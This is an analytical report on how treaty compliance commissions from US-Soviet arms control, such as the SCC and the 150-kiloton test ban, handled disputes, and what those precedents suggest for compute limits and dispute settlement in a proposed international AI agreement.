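# Treaty bodies for settling technical compliance disputes, and what they offer an AI agreement

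## What a compliance commission does, and what an AI agreement would ask of it

A compliance commission is a standing body, set up by a treaty, where the parties discuss whether each of them is keeping the rules. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, along with their first agreements on strategic nuclear arms, and soon needed it. One of those agreements forbade converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators had never settled how large a heavy missile was. When the Soviet Union put a new missile, much bigger than its predecessor, into existing silos, many in Washington thought this violated the agreement, but the Soviet Union could reply that no agreed text classed the missile as heavy.

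Gaps of this sort turn up in most treaties about technology, because negotiators write for the machines they know. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence would probably have more of them than most. Such an agreement would most naturally limit giant computing jobs, but engineers can also make an AI system more capable in several ways that look nothing like those jobs, and even the people using a technique might not know whether the agreement allows it. Somebody would have to settle those cases. Arms control offers about fifty years of practice at this, some of it good, but it is unclear how much would carry over to AI.

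### Consulting, judging and enforcing

Most arms control commissions only consult. They bring the parties together so that one can ask about something another has done, and the parties exchange information and look for an answer both can accept. A judge also hears both sides, but then makes a decision that binds the loser. Enforcement is a later step, in which someone makes the violator stop or penalizes it.

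The 1972 commission was the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), set up under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side's defences against missile attack. Article XIII charged the SCC with considering questions about compliance and situations that a party might find ambiguous, and left each government to supply information voluntarily. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, describes the SCC as a forum with no power to impose sanctions, in which each country had a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. Later commissions followed the same pattern. Podvig and Woolf (2019) point out in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that none of the treaties between Washington and Moscow set up an autonomous organisation to collect data, adjudicate disputes and enforce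 the result.

Sessions usually produce modest results. Most questions are technical, and they end when one side explains what it was doing or when the two sides adjust a procedure. If the dispute is over the treaty's wording, the parties can write an agreed statement, which records how they will read or apply a term from then on. They are not obliged to reach agreement. Governments can also bypass the commission and use embassies or letters between leaders, and a government that remains dissatisfied can leave the treaty.

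A compliance commission offers weak protection against a government that has decided to cheat. Podvig and Woolf still judge that the consultative approach has worked over the years, because the parties could share technical data and devise compromises, but they stress that it depends on political leaders wanting to compromise. A stronger design was probably not possible, since neither superpower was likely to let a third party rule on its nuclear forces, and no third party could have made either of them obey.

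The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is more like a judge. The OPCW has its own inspectors, and the Council acts on behalf of nearly every state in the world and can take a position on a member's conduct against that member's wishes. It still depends on governments and the United Nations for anything like coercion.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut US and Soviet long-range missiles, bombers and warheads. New START later replaced it and set lower limits.

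| Body | Treaty | Years in force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) | ABM Treaty (also served the 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive arms) | 1972–2002 | United States; Soviet Union, later Russia |
| Special Verification Commission | INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | United States; Soviet Union, later Russia and other successor states |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) | START | 1994–2009 | United States; Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as Soviet successors |
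| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START | 2011–2026 | United States; Russia |
| OPCW Executive Council | Chemical Weapons Convention | since 1997 | 193 states |

### Facts, rules and machines nobody foresaw

Disputes reach these bodies for different reasons, and the reason goes a long way towards deciding what a commission can do.

In a question of fact, the parties agree on what the treaty forbids but disagree about what one of them did. The United States concluded that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to a range beyond 500 kilometres, and had then deployed it on mobile launchers. The INF Treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, but it did not allow a party to put the same missile on a road-mobile launcher afterwards. The dispute therefore depended largely on whether the missile in the early tests was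 the 9M729. According to Podvig and Woolf, Russia apparently insisted that it was a different missile. Evidence might have settled this where cleverer drafting in the commission could not, but the United States never released its evidence to Russia or the public.

A dispute over a rule is different because everyone can see what was done. START prohibited a party from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and it required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones. In 2007 Russia flew its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads on board and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Both governments knew what had flown, but they still had to settle whether a missile essentially identical to its predecessor could count as new. Podvig and Woolf think that it normally could not, and that the breach could even be called militarily significant. The United States chose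 not to press the point, and the START commission found a way to treat the missile as compliant. Consultation suits this sort of case because the parties can agree to read their own rule differently.

Disputes can also arise over technologies that a treaty's drafters did not foresee. Around 2000, Russian officials began to complain that armed American drones fell under the INF ban on ground-launched cruise missiles. The complaint had some basis, since such a drone takes off from the ground, flies without a pilot and can deliver a weapon hundreds of kilometres away. But the treaty dated from 1987 and was meant to eliminate a particular generation of missiles. The United States denied any violation, and the two governments never settled the matter.

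The ABM negotiators could not predict what might one day replace interceptor missiles and radars, so they attached Agreed Statement D, which covered future systems "based on other physical principles" (lasers are the usual example). They left specific limits on such systems open, but the statement obliged the parties to discuss them in the SCC, according to NTI, a nonprofit that keeps summaries of arms control treaties.

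Real disputes tend to mix disagreements about the facts with disagreements about what the rule means. In the early 1980s the United States spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory. Moscow said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and also proposed a reading of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. Even the 9M729 case was not purely factual, because the INF Treaty defined the range of a cruise missile rather vaguely. A commission hearing such a case has to find out which disagreement is preventing a settlement.

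Disputes over AI can be sorted the same way. Whether a data centre ran a forbidden training job last March is a question of fact, while whether two permitted jobs on the same model add up to one forbidden job is a question of rule. A method published next year may also fall outside every definition in the agreement. Such gaps came up occasionally under the missile treaties, but they could easily be a commission's main business in AI, where methods change from year to year.

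### National technical means

A party has to notice something before it can raise a question of fact. Washington and Moscow checked each other with their own satellites, sensors and signals collection, which the treaties call national technical means. The ABM Treaty made these tools more useful by having each party promise not to interfere with the other's and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. It did not require either party to change its existing construction practices to make itself easier to watch.

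Later treaties also required the two countries to cooperate on verification. The INF Treaty was the first between them to include intrusive inspections. It let each side inspect certain assembly plants, storage centres, deployment areas and test sites in the other's territory, and it provided for permanent monitoring outside one assembly facility in each country. Those inspections ended in May 2001, after which both governments again monitored compliance without access to each other's sites.

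Even when the two sides held data from the same exchange, each did its own analysis and reached its own verdict, partly because the treaties gave nobody else the authority and partly because the data needed interpretation. A satellite image may be consistent with either compliance or a violation, and the treaty text may not clearly cover the activity it shows. Podvig and Woolf conclude that assessments of compliance are "almost always a matter of judgment", sometimes a political one. Secrecy makes disputes harder to settle, because a government that is quite sure of a violation may still be unwilling to present its evidence if doing so could reveal how it was obtained.

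The governments aimed to detect a significant violation early enough to respond to it, rather than to be certain of compliance. Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF measures gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would get some sign of a militarily meaningful deployment. The other side could live with a small undetected violation for a while, and complain if it came to light.

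### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has written a detailed set of rules of this kind for AI. By its own account in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI has shifted since 2023 from technical research towards policy and communications. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a model agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the draft would ban training runs above a fixed size, put medium-sized ones under supervision, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites and restrict research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent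 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), published in conference proceedings in July, restates the proposal with the same limits on training but refers readers to the longer paper for the articles themselves. No government has adopted the draft, and its four authors write that the political will for it does not yet exist. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods could well end in human extinction. The draft is useful even to readers who reject that view and the ban, because its fifteen articles contain enough definitions, numbers and deadlines to test a disputed case against. This report uses it as a worked example and does not recommend signing it.

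The draft's process for disputes borrows more from the Chemical Weapons Convention than from the SCC. A government with a concern notifies the other party, which has five days to clarify. If that fails, the matter goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. MIRI describes the council as a possible neutral arbitrator. If the council confirmed a violation, it could require extra monitoring, order a party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action, which as a last resort could include cyber and military operations. One body would therefore consult, judge and start enforcement, a combination of powers that none of the US-Soviet commissions had.

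Yet the draft also commits the United States and China to run their own verification using their intelligence services. Although the council formally has a judge's powers, each government would still form its own opinion about compliance, as Washington and Moscow did.

### How a model improves without a large training run

The draft's central limits apply to training, so it matters a good deal what training is. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, a computer adjusts those numbers step by step until the model does better on its training material. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is

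$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training material. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard yardstick for AI hardware, would get through roughly $10^{22}$ FLOP in a week at full speed. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at around $4 \times 10^{24}$, some four hundred times as much.

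Counting FLOP works fairly well as a measure of the effort that went into training a model from scratch, but less well for anything done to the model afterward.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised body of material. Developers often do it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Together, the two make up most of post-training. By the same formula, fine-tuning the 10-billion-parameter model above on 1 billion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the original run. This can still matter a lot, because the model already has broad knowledge from its first training and the new material teaches it to apply that knowledge to tasks such as long mathematical problems. Reinforcement learning can use far more compute than this example, but whoever does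 it starts from a model that somebody else has already paid to train. Many such models exist. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 had been trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by 2025.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The developer puts many questions to the teacher, keeps the good answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The developer has to run the teacher, but doesn't have to repeat the enormous training run that made it strong. Training the student takes only as much compute as its own size and training data require. The student therefore gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training run, while its own FLOP count looks harmless.

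Scaffolding is software around a model that makes it more capable without changing its parameters, so it may require no training. It can include access to tools, a memory, a loop that sends the model back to its task, or several copies working together. A model on its own makes one attempt at writing a program, but in a scaffold it can run the program, read the error message and try again for hours, or ten copies can try and another copy can pick the best result. The extra computation goes into running the model (inference) and adds no training FLOP.

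The MIRI draft's definition of a training run names fine-tuning and would also cover the student's training in distillation, since both adjust parameters, but it excludes methods that leave the parameters unchanged. Better algorithms and data also gradually make models more capable at any given FLOP count. The draft uses an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. On that estimate, a run that needs $10^{24}$ FLOP today would need only about $10^{23}$ in two years, so models could keep getting more capable even if nobody broke the limit.

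Governments would also learn less about AI by watching from outside than they did about missiles. MIRI's team thinks that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-class chips, from signs such as their buildings and power supply. But finding a data centre reveals little about whether its chips are serving customers, generating a teacher model's answers for distillation or training a new model. The draft relies on inspectors, on-site monitoring equipment and whistleblowers to establish that.

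How much this matters depends on how large an error the parties can tolerate. Podvig and Woolf observe that treaties between Washington and Moscow were normally robust enough to survive a significant violation and leave the other side time to respond. With thousands of warheads on each side, a few illegal missiles changed little. Scher and colleagues believe that AI allows no such margin, because a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human survival, would be an irreversible threat. That belief is contested, but it explains why their draft would give a government only five days to explain a suspicious act. By comparison, the United States first raised its concerns about the Russian cruise missile in 2013, and the INF commission did not hold a formal meeting on it until late 2016.

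## Writing the rule: numerical limits or the judgement of a commission

A government with five days to explain a suspicious act will find it easier if the rule is a numerical limit. Drafters can write a bright-line threshold, a numerical limit that decides a case without further judgement once the quantity is known. They can also ban something in general terms, such as training that brings superintelligence materially closer, and let a commission decide which acts the ban covers. Most agreements contain both kinds of rule.

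With a numerical limit, a laboratory knows before it starts whether its project is legal, and another government can apply the same test independently. But engineers can plan a training run at 99 percent of the limit and find ways to get more out of it. The limit also becomes outdated as the technology changes. A commission with discretion can keep up with the technology and can treat a harmless project differently from a dangerous one of the same size. However, it may deadlock if all its members have to agree, and letting a majority decide creates a risk that the majority will favour its friends.

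### What each choice takes for granted

The case for a numerical limit depends on three conditions: the quantity corresponds at least roughly to the danger, the parties can measure it with an error smaller than the margin they care about, and they agree on what counts toward the total. If these conditions hold, work just below the limit is not much of a problem, because a sensible drafter sets the limit some way below the dangerous level and expects people to work close to it.

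Leaving the decision to a commission assumes that it can tell dangerous projects from harmless ones better than a numerical limit would. For AI, this is doubtful at present. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but they settled on limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A commission reviewing an application for a training run couldn't either, and testing the model afterwards would be too late to prevent its creation.

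The commission also has to be able to decide. If it deadlocks, the default applies. In a body that only consults, the disputed activity usually continues while the members disagree. Where a project needs permission first, disagreement stops it, and either side can hold up a rival's harmless work by refusing to sign. A numerical limit protects against that kind of abuse, which is probably the best argument for one between two governments that distrust each other.

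### The 150-kiloton limit

In their commentary on the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues credit numerical caps with "preempting disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language." Their example is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, or about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb). The treaty is a good test of the claim because its rule was very simple.

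The two delegations needed only about three weeks to write the treaty. Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet negotiator, recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that they had the text printed with a blank for the yield limit, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev were to fill in at their summit. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a sliding scale that allowed more tests at lower yields, with one or two a year above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four at 500 kilotons, and so on. The Americans would not discuss figures at that stage. The Soviet delegation also saw that such a scale would need stricter monitoring than Moscow was ready to accept, and that a treaty permitting megaton tests would look bad abroad.

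Accounts conflict on how the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons. An American official told Timerbaev ten years later that the US military had wanted 600, that Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister had settled on 200, and that Nixon then talked Brezhnev down to 150. Timerbaev was not in the room and does not vouch for this account. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the figure went up instead. The US arms control agency had recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised it to 150 overnight because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least that much. In both accounts, the limit came from bargaining over what would be acceptable for the weapons programmes. Van der Vink and Paine add that seismic stations abroad could readily have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, and that the limit removed a possible Soviet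 advantage, since large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site.

The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, almost two years after the signing, and both sides could test as they liked in the meantime. Van der Vink and Paine report that American prototypes in this period had yields two to seven times the coming limit. In 1987 the director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, testified that tests just before the deadline had given the United States enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II. An AI agreement that announced its limit well in advance would probably lead to a similar rush before the deadline. The treaty's limit also mattered less over time, as missiles became more accurate and designers got better at extrapolating from smaller explosions.

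Even the numerical limit had some leeway. Designers cannot predict the yield of a new device exactly, so the Soviet side raised the idea of an understanding about mistakes. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but either party could ask for consultations about them. People in the field called this the "whoops" clause. It was reasonable, since otherwise an honest designer would have to stay far below the limit or risk an accusation. But the understanding gave no figure for "slight" and no test for "unintended", so the parties had to judge both under a rule that was supposed to need no judgement.

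### What the seismometers could show

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) left each side to check the other with its own national technical means, which in practice meant recording seismic waves from thousands of kilometres away. A 150-kiloton explosion was easy to detect and identify as a nuclear test, but its size was much harder to estimate.

Analysts first averaged the strength of the signal at many stations into a magnitude, $M$. They then worked back to the yield, $q$, in kilotons, through a formula of the form

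$$M = a + b\log_{10} q + \text{bias correction}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from past explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for the rock underneath the test site. The upper mantle below Nevada is hot and absorbs a good deal of the signal, while the rock below the Soviet sites in Kazakhstan and the Arctic absorbs less. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces a larger signal than the same explosion in Nevada, and an analyst who applies the Nevada formula without correction will overestimate it. American scientists had known of the problem since the mid-1960s. Van der Vink and Paine give the example of Longshot, an American test in Alaska in 1965 with a yield of 80 kilotons, for which the Nevada formula gave 300.

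Because the relation is logarithmic, an error of $\delta$ in the magnitude multiplies the estimated yield by $10^{\delta/b}$. The United States kept its own values secret, but if $b$ is 0.75, an error of only 0.2 makes a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 277 kilotons. If a country tested a hundred times at exactly 150 kilotons, random scatter would lead even a perfectly calibrated observer to put about half of those tests above the limit. A single high reading therefore proves very little, and analysts have to look at the whole pattern and decide how much doubt to accept before calling it a violation.

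The negotiators had anticipated this problem. In a protocol to the treaty, each side promised to hand over the geology of its test sites and the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the United States did not ratify. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban instead. The Reagan administration opposed further limits on testing and, in van der Vink and Paine's view, saw early ratification as a step towards them. Some senators also objected that nobody could measure Soviet tests well enough. Doubts about the measurements therefore helped to delay ratification, which in turn delayed the exchange of data that would have improved them. The Soviet Union did not hand over its data until June 1988.

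Both countries declared that they were observing the limit anyway, but some American estimates of Soviet tests came out above 150 kilotons, and in 1987 President Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. Hafemeister (2005), who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing at the time, recounts in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that six agencies had considered the question and split evenly, and that Reagan broke the tie. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not think a violation was likely, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense did. All six had the same seismic records but disagreed about the size of the bias correction for the main Soviet site.

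Hafemeister thinks that the official correction was much too low, and that the administration politicised the process to relieve the pressure from Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete ban. He was a participant with a side, and van der Vink and Paine also plainly favoured tighter limits on testing, but the technical point doesn't depend on their motives. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise traced the claims of cheating to a failure to allow properly for the difference in geology. Van der Vink and Paine report that with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but all of them fell within the scatter expected from a country that was complying.

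Better access eventually settled the matter. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans used CORRTEX, a method in which a cable near the explosion records how fast the shock front moves outward through the rock. This gives the yield without any assumption about how seismic waves travel to the other side of the world. The first President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister complains that the seismic evidence should have been enough, but the politics changed only after the on-site measurements.

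A new protocol of June 1990 made such access permanent. According to FAS, it provided for the shock-front method for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and for on-site inspection above 35. Both figures were far below the 150-kiloton limit, so a test could reach the limit without close measurement only if its yield far exceeded the plan or the testing state had greatly understated the planned yield. The treaty finally entered into force that December.

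Scher and colleagues are therefore right in a narrow sense. None of these arguments was about what 150 kilotons meant, and a treaty that forbade "large" tests would surely have produced quarrels over the word. But the cap left the parties to argue over whether tests had exceeded it, and that question of fact soured relations for years. Assessing compliance from the measurements still required judgement. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, observes that calling a treaty verifiable requires first deciding how much risk is acceptable and what counts as significant noncompliance. The 1974 treaty obliged the parties to consult about doubts but set up no standing commission. A commission might have arranged the exchange of calibration data earlier, though only if both governments had wanted it.

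### Counting several explosions as one

The treaty did not apply to peaceful explosions, which left a large gap. The Soviet Union was using nuclear devices to stimulate oil fields, create underground storage and experiment with digging canals, and it wanted to continue. But a device for digging a canal works like a weapon, so a government could easily have passed off a weapons test as civil engineering. The two sides closed the gap in 1976 with a companion treaty, which took them eighteen months to agree on, compared with three weeks for the treaty that contained only the numerical limit.

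The United States and the Soviet Union distinguished peaceful nuclear explosions from weapons tests mainly by location, so inspectors did not have to examine a device and guess what its owner intended. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, the treaty covered every explosion outside the declared weapons test sites and set the same 150-kiloton limit that applied to weapons tests. An agreed statement added that developing a new explosive was not a peaceful application, so that work had to take place at a weapons test site.

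Digging a canal can require a row of simultaneous explosions, so the treaty set limits for groups as well as for single explosions. It defined a group explosion as two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, at points that lines of up to 40 kilometres could connect. Each explosion in the group had to stay within 150 kilotons, and the group as a whole within 1,500. If the total was above 150, a party could go ahead only if the other side could identify and measure each explosion separately. This condition mattered because a total of 600 kilotons could be four legal explosions or one illegal one, and the two might look much the same from far away.

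These provisions formed a counting rule that defined which events belonged together, what limit applied to each and to the total, and what followed if nobody could distinguish the individual events within the group. The parties also set up a Joint Consultative Commission to discuss compliance questions and work out further details of inspection. An AI agreement would need a very similar counting rule, because developers build a model through a series of training runs.

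### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft sets three limits, all in FLOP.

| Limit | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | any training run | ban above this figure |
| $10^{23}$ | post-training, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | ban above this figure |
| $10^{22}$ | any training run | advance report, approval and monitoring above this figure |

Scher and colleagues put the main ban slightly below the training runs of models near the frontier in August 2025. They expect models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of the time, but wanted a buffer in case the algorithms improved. They set a lower limit for post-training because 50 to 100 models had already passed $10^{24}$ by mid-2025. Many are openly available for download, so a treaty cannot take them back, but it can try to stop people from improving them substantially. The lower limit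 would also reduce the incentive to rush before the deadline, since anyone who trained a very large model in time could do only limited further work on it.

The monitoring limit is consistent with another number in the draft, which allows up to 16 H100-class chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and about two years to reach $10^{24}$. A hobbyist would be unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and a secret project would find it impractical to reach the higher one on a cluster of that size.

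The draft contains part of a counting rule. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and less precise operations take fewer computing resources. To stop developers from exploiting this, the draft counts either the raw total of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It is less clear about which operations to add up. The articles on training do not say when successive runs on the same model count as one. The definition of post-training also covers any training after a model's first run, although the commentary describes the post-training limit as one for models older than the agreement. The negotiators of 1976 spent much of their effort on gaps like this one.

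Declared training runs should be easier to measure than nuclear tests were. Before a run above the monitoring limit, a government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Undeclared runs would be hard to measure, as nuclear tests were. Suppose intelligence services learn that a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s ran for thirty days. At full speed it would have performed about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, but real training runs reach only a fraction of full speed. At 30 percent the total is about $7.7 \times 10^{23}$, below the ban's threshold, and at 50 percent it is $1.3 \times 10^{24}$, above it. Overlapping rules are a sensible answer to poor measurement, and the draft would not depend on this estimate alone because the hidden cluster would itself be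 a violation.

Between the monitoring limit and the ban, the draft relies on discretion. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, can order a pause if a model in training shows worrying abilities. It also keeps a list of permitted techniques, and runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP may use only those. A new training method is therefore off limits for these runs until the staff add it to the list, whereas under the INF Treaty a new kind of machine, such as the armed drone, was arguably legal until somebody showed otherwise. The parties would still argue over matters such as whether a modified version of a listed method is the same method. The staff can also grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP, but either the United States or China can veto an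 exception.

### The power to change a limit

A fixed limit on training compute would become outdated faster than the 150-kiloton limit did, because better algorithms keep lowering the FLOP needed for a given ability. The draft restricts research on such algorithms. It also lets the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council decides by consensus, so both the United States and China would have to agree.

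The emergency power is not much use against gradual algorithmic progress. At a threefold improvement each year, algorithms gain only about 9 percent in thirty days, which the council could deal with at an annual review. The power makes more sense for a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After a comparable advance, the Director-General would have to lower the ban's threshold from $10^{24}$ to about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ to hold abilities where they were, and would want to do it before laboratories could exploit the discovery.

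A month later either member of the council could restore the old limit by withholding its consent. A country whose laboratories had mastered the new method first would have a motive to do so. Deadlock therefore results in the looser rule here, but in the stricter one for individual training runs. The text gives each council member a veto over the staff's decisions but does not make clear whether a member could use it during the thirty days, or whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on day 31. It also does not address what happens to a run that was legal when it started.

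### Where existing laws draw the line

Legislators have already had to define a large AI model. Their laws mostly require documentation, safety planning and reporting, so they can set the threshold higher and accept more errors than they could for a ban.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. As an indicative criterion, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The count of training compute is cumulative and includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. For distillation, this would include at least the computing a developer uses to produce the teacher's answers, which an ordinary count of the student's training would miss.

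The Commission's guidelines also set out when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result as a provider in its own right. This happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original or, if the company cannot find out that figure, more than a third of the relevant threshold. The ratio is easy to apply, and it serves the Commission's aim of sparing small firms the paperwork of large ones well enough. But it allows more modification of a bigger model, which is odd if the concern is dangerous abilities. A company could use up to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to modify a model trained with $10^{25}$ without becoming a provider, which is 33 times what the MIRI draft would allow.

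California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its work into stages.

New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation directly. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million in computing costs. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, so a distilled model could be covered however few operations its own training took. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, on the basis of amendments to bring it much closer to California's SB 53. That law has no distillation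 clause, so the June 2025 wording may not reflect New York's current rule.

### Combining a number with limited discretion

All of these texts start from a numerical threshold, but none relies on it alone. The EU lets a company argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it as posing such a risk. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

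An AI agreement between rival powers would probably do best with a similar mixture. A fixed number would settle most cases, and a counting rule would specify which training runs to count together, how to treat a teacher model's output and how much error to tolerate. The commission would have a narrow power to revise the number. Negotiators could let it only lower the limit, cap the size of each change and exempt runs that inspectors have already approved. If an exempt run proved dangerous, the draft's separate power to pause training runs would cover it. These restrictions would preserve most of the predictability that makes a number attractive, but would slow the response if a breakthrough required a larger change than the cap allowed.

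The hardest question to settle would be what happens when an emergency change expires. Under the draft, the change lapses unless both powers approve it. On the European model, it would stand unless a member objected, but with only two members, each holding a veto, the result would be nearly the same. The change would be more durable if removing it required a joint decision. Either power could then keep a stricter limit in place against the other's wishes, once an international official had imposed it. Washington and Beijing might accept that for a change of limited size and duration, but it is hard to imagine either accepting it for the whole rule.

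## Setting up the body: mandate, members, votes and secrecy

Negotiators have to settle what a commission may discuss, who sits on it, how it decides and who hears the result before they give it power over a limit. Washington and Moscow settled these questions in 1972 and 1973, and their later commissions kept most of the answers. None of those commissions decided by majority vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention introduced voting in a council of 41 states. The MIRI draft borrows the idea of a council but starts it with only two members.

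### What the commission may discuss

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty provided for a commission in May 1972 and listed its functions. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) formally created the SCC that December and also put it in charge of a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Nine short regulations followed in May 1973. The commission could amend these itself, so the two governments could change its procedures without reopening the treaty.

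The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing that the committee published six weeks later with deletions, reproduces the seven functions in Article XIII. In the commission, the parties would

1. consider questions about compliance, and related situations "which may be considered ambiguous";
2. provide, voluntarily, whatever information either of them thought necessary to give confidence in compliance;
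3. consider unintended interference with national technical means;
4. consider changes in the strategic situation that had a bearing on the treaty;
5. agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems where the treaty required it;
6. consider proposals to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
7. consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

Only the fifth function required the parties to agree on anything. They had to "consider" questions about compliance but not resolve them, so a government that listened and changed nothing had met its obligation under Article XIII.

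The word "ambiguous" was still useful. It let a government ask about an odd activity before deciding that it was a violation, and the other government could explain without defending itself against a charge. Sidney Graybeal, the first US commissioner, told the senators that both halves of the first function had been the basis for exchanges in the SCC. The word "unintended" in the third function probably had a similar purpose, since it let the two sides fix accidental interference as a practical problem without alleging deliberate interference, which would have broken the treaty.

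The broad mandate also gave the SCC plenty of ordinary work. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, testified that compliance questions took up only a small fraction of its discussions and that nearly all the rest concerned implementation. Its first big task was to write procedures for dismantling weapons, and the United States did not raise a compliance issue until early 1975. By then the delegations knew each other and had finished a difficult job together, which probably helped them deal with compliance issues. An AI commission would have similar work from the start, such as agreeing on how to count operations on a new kind of chip.

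A broad mandate can also tempt negotiators to leave their hardest problems to the commission. SALT II, a 1979 treaty on offensive arms that never entered into force, would have required the SCC to work out criteria for deciding which future aircraft counted as heavy bombers. Graybeal said the US government had trouble with these criteria internally and had not yet presented them to the Soviets. He wanted the commissioner to follow treaty negotiations closely, partly to stop negotiators from "solving" a problem by assigning it to the SCC. The same warning applies to an AI agreement that leaves its commission to define what counts as a training run.

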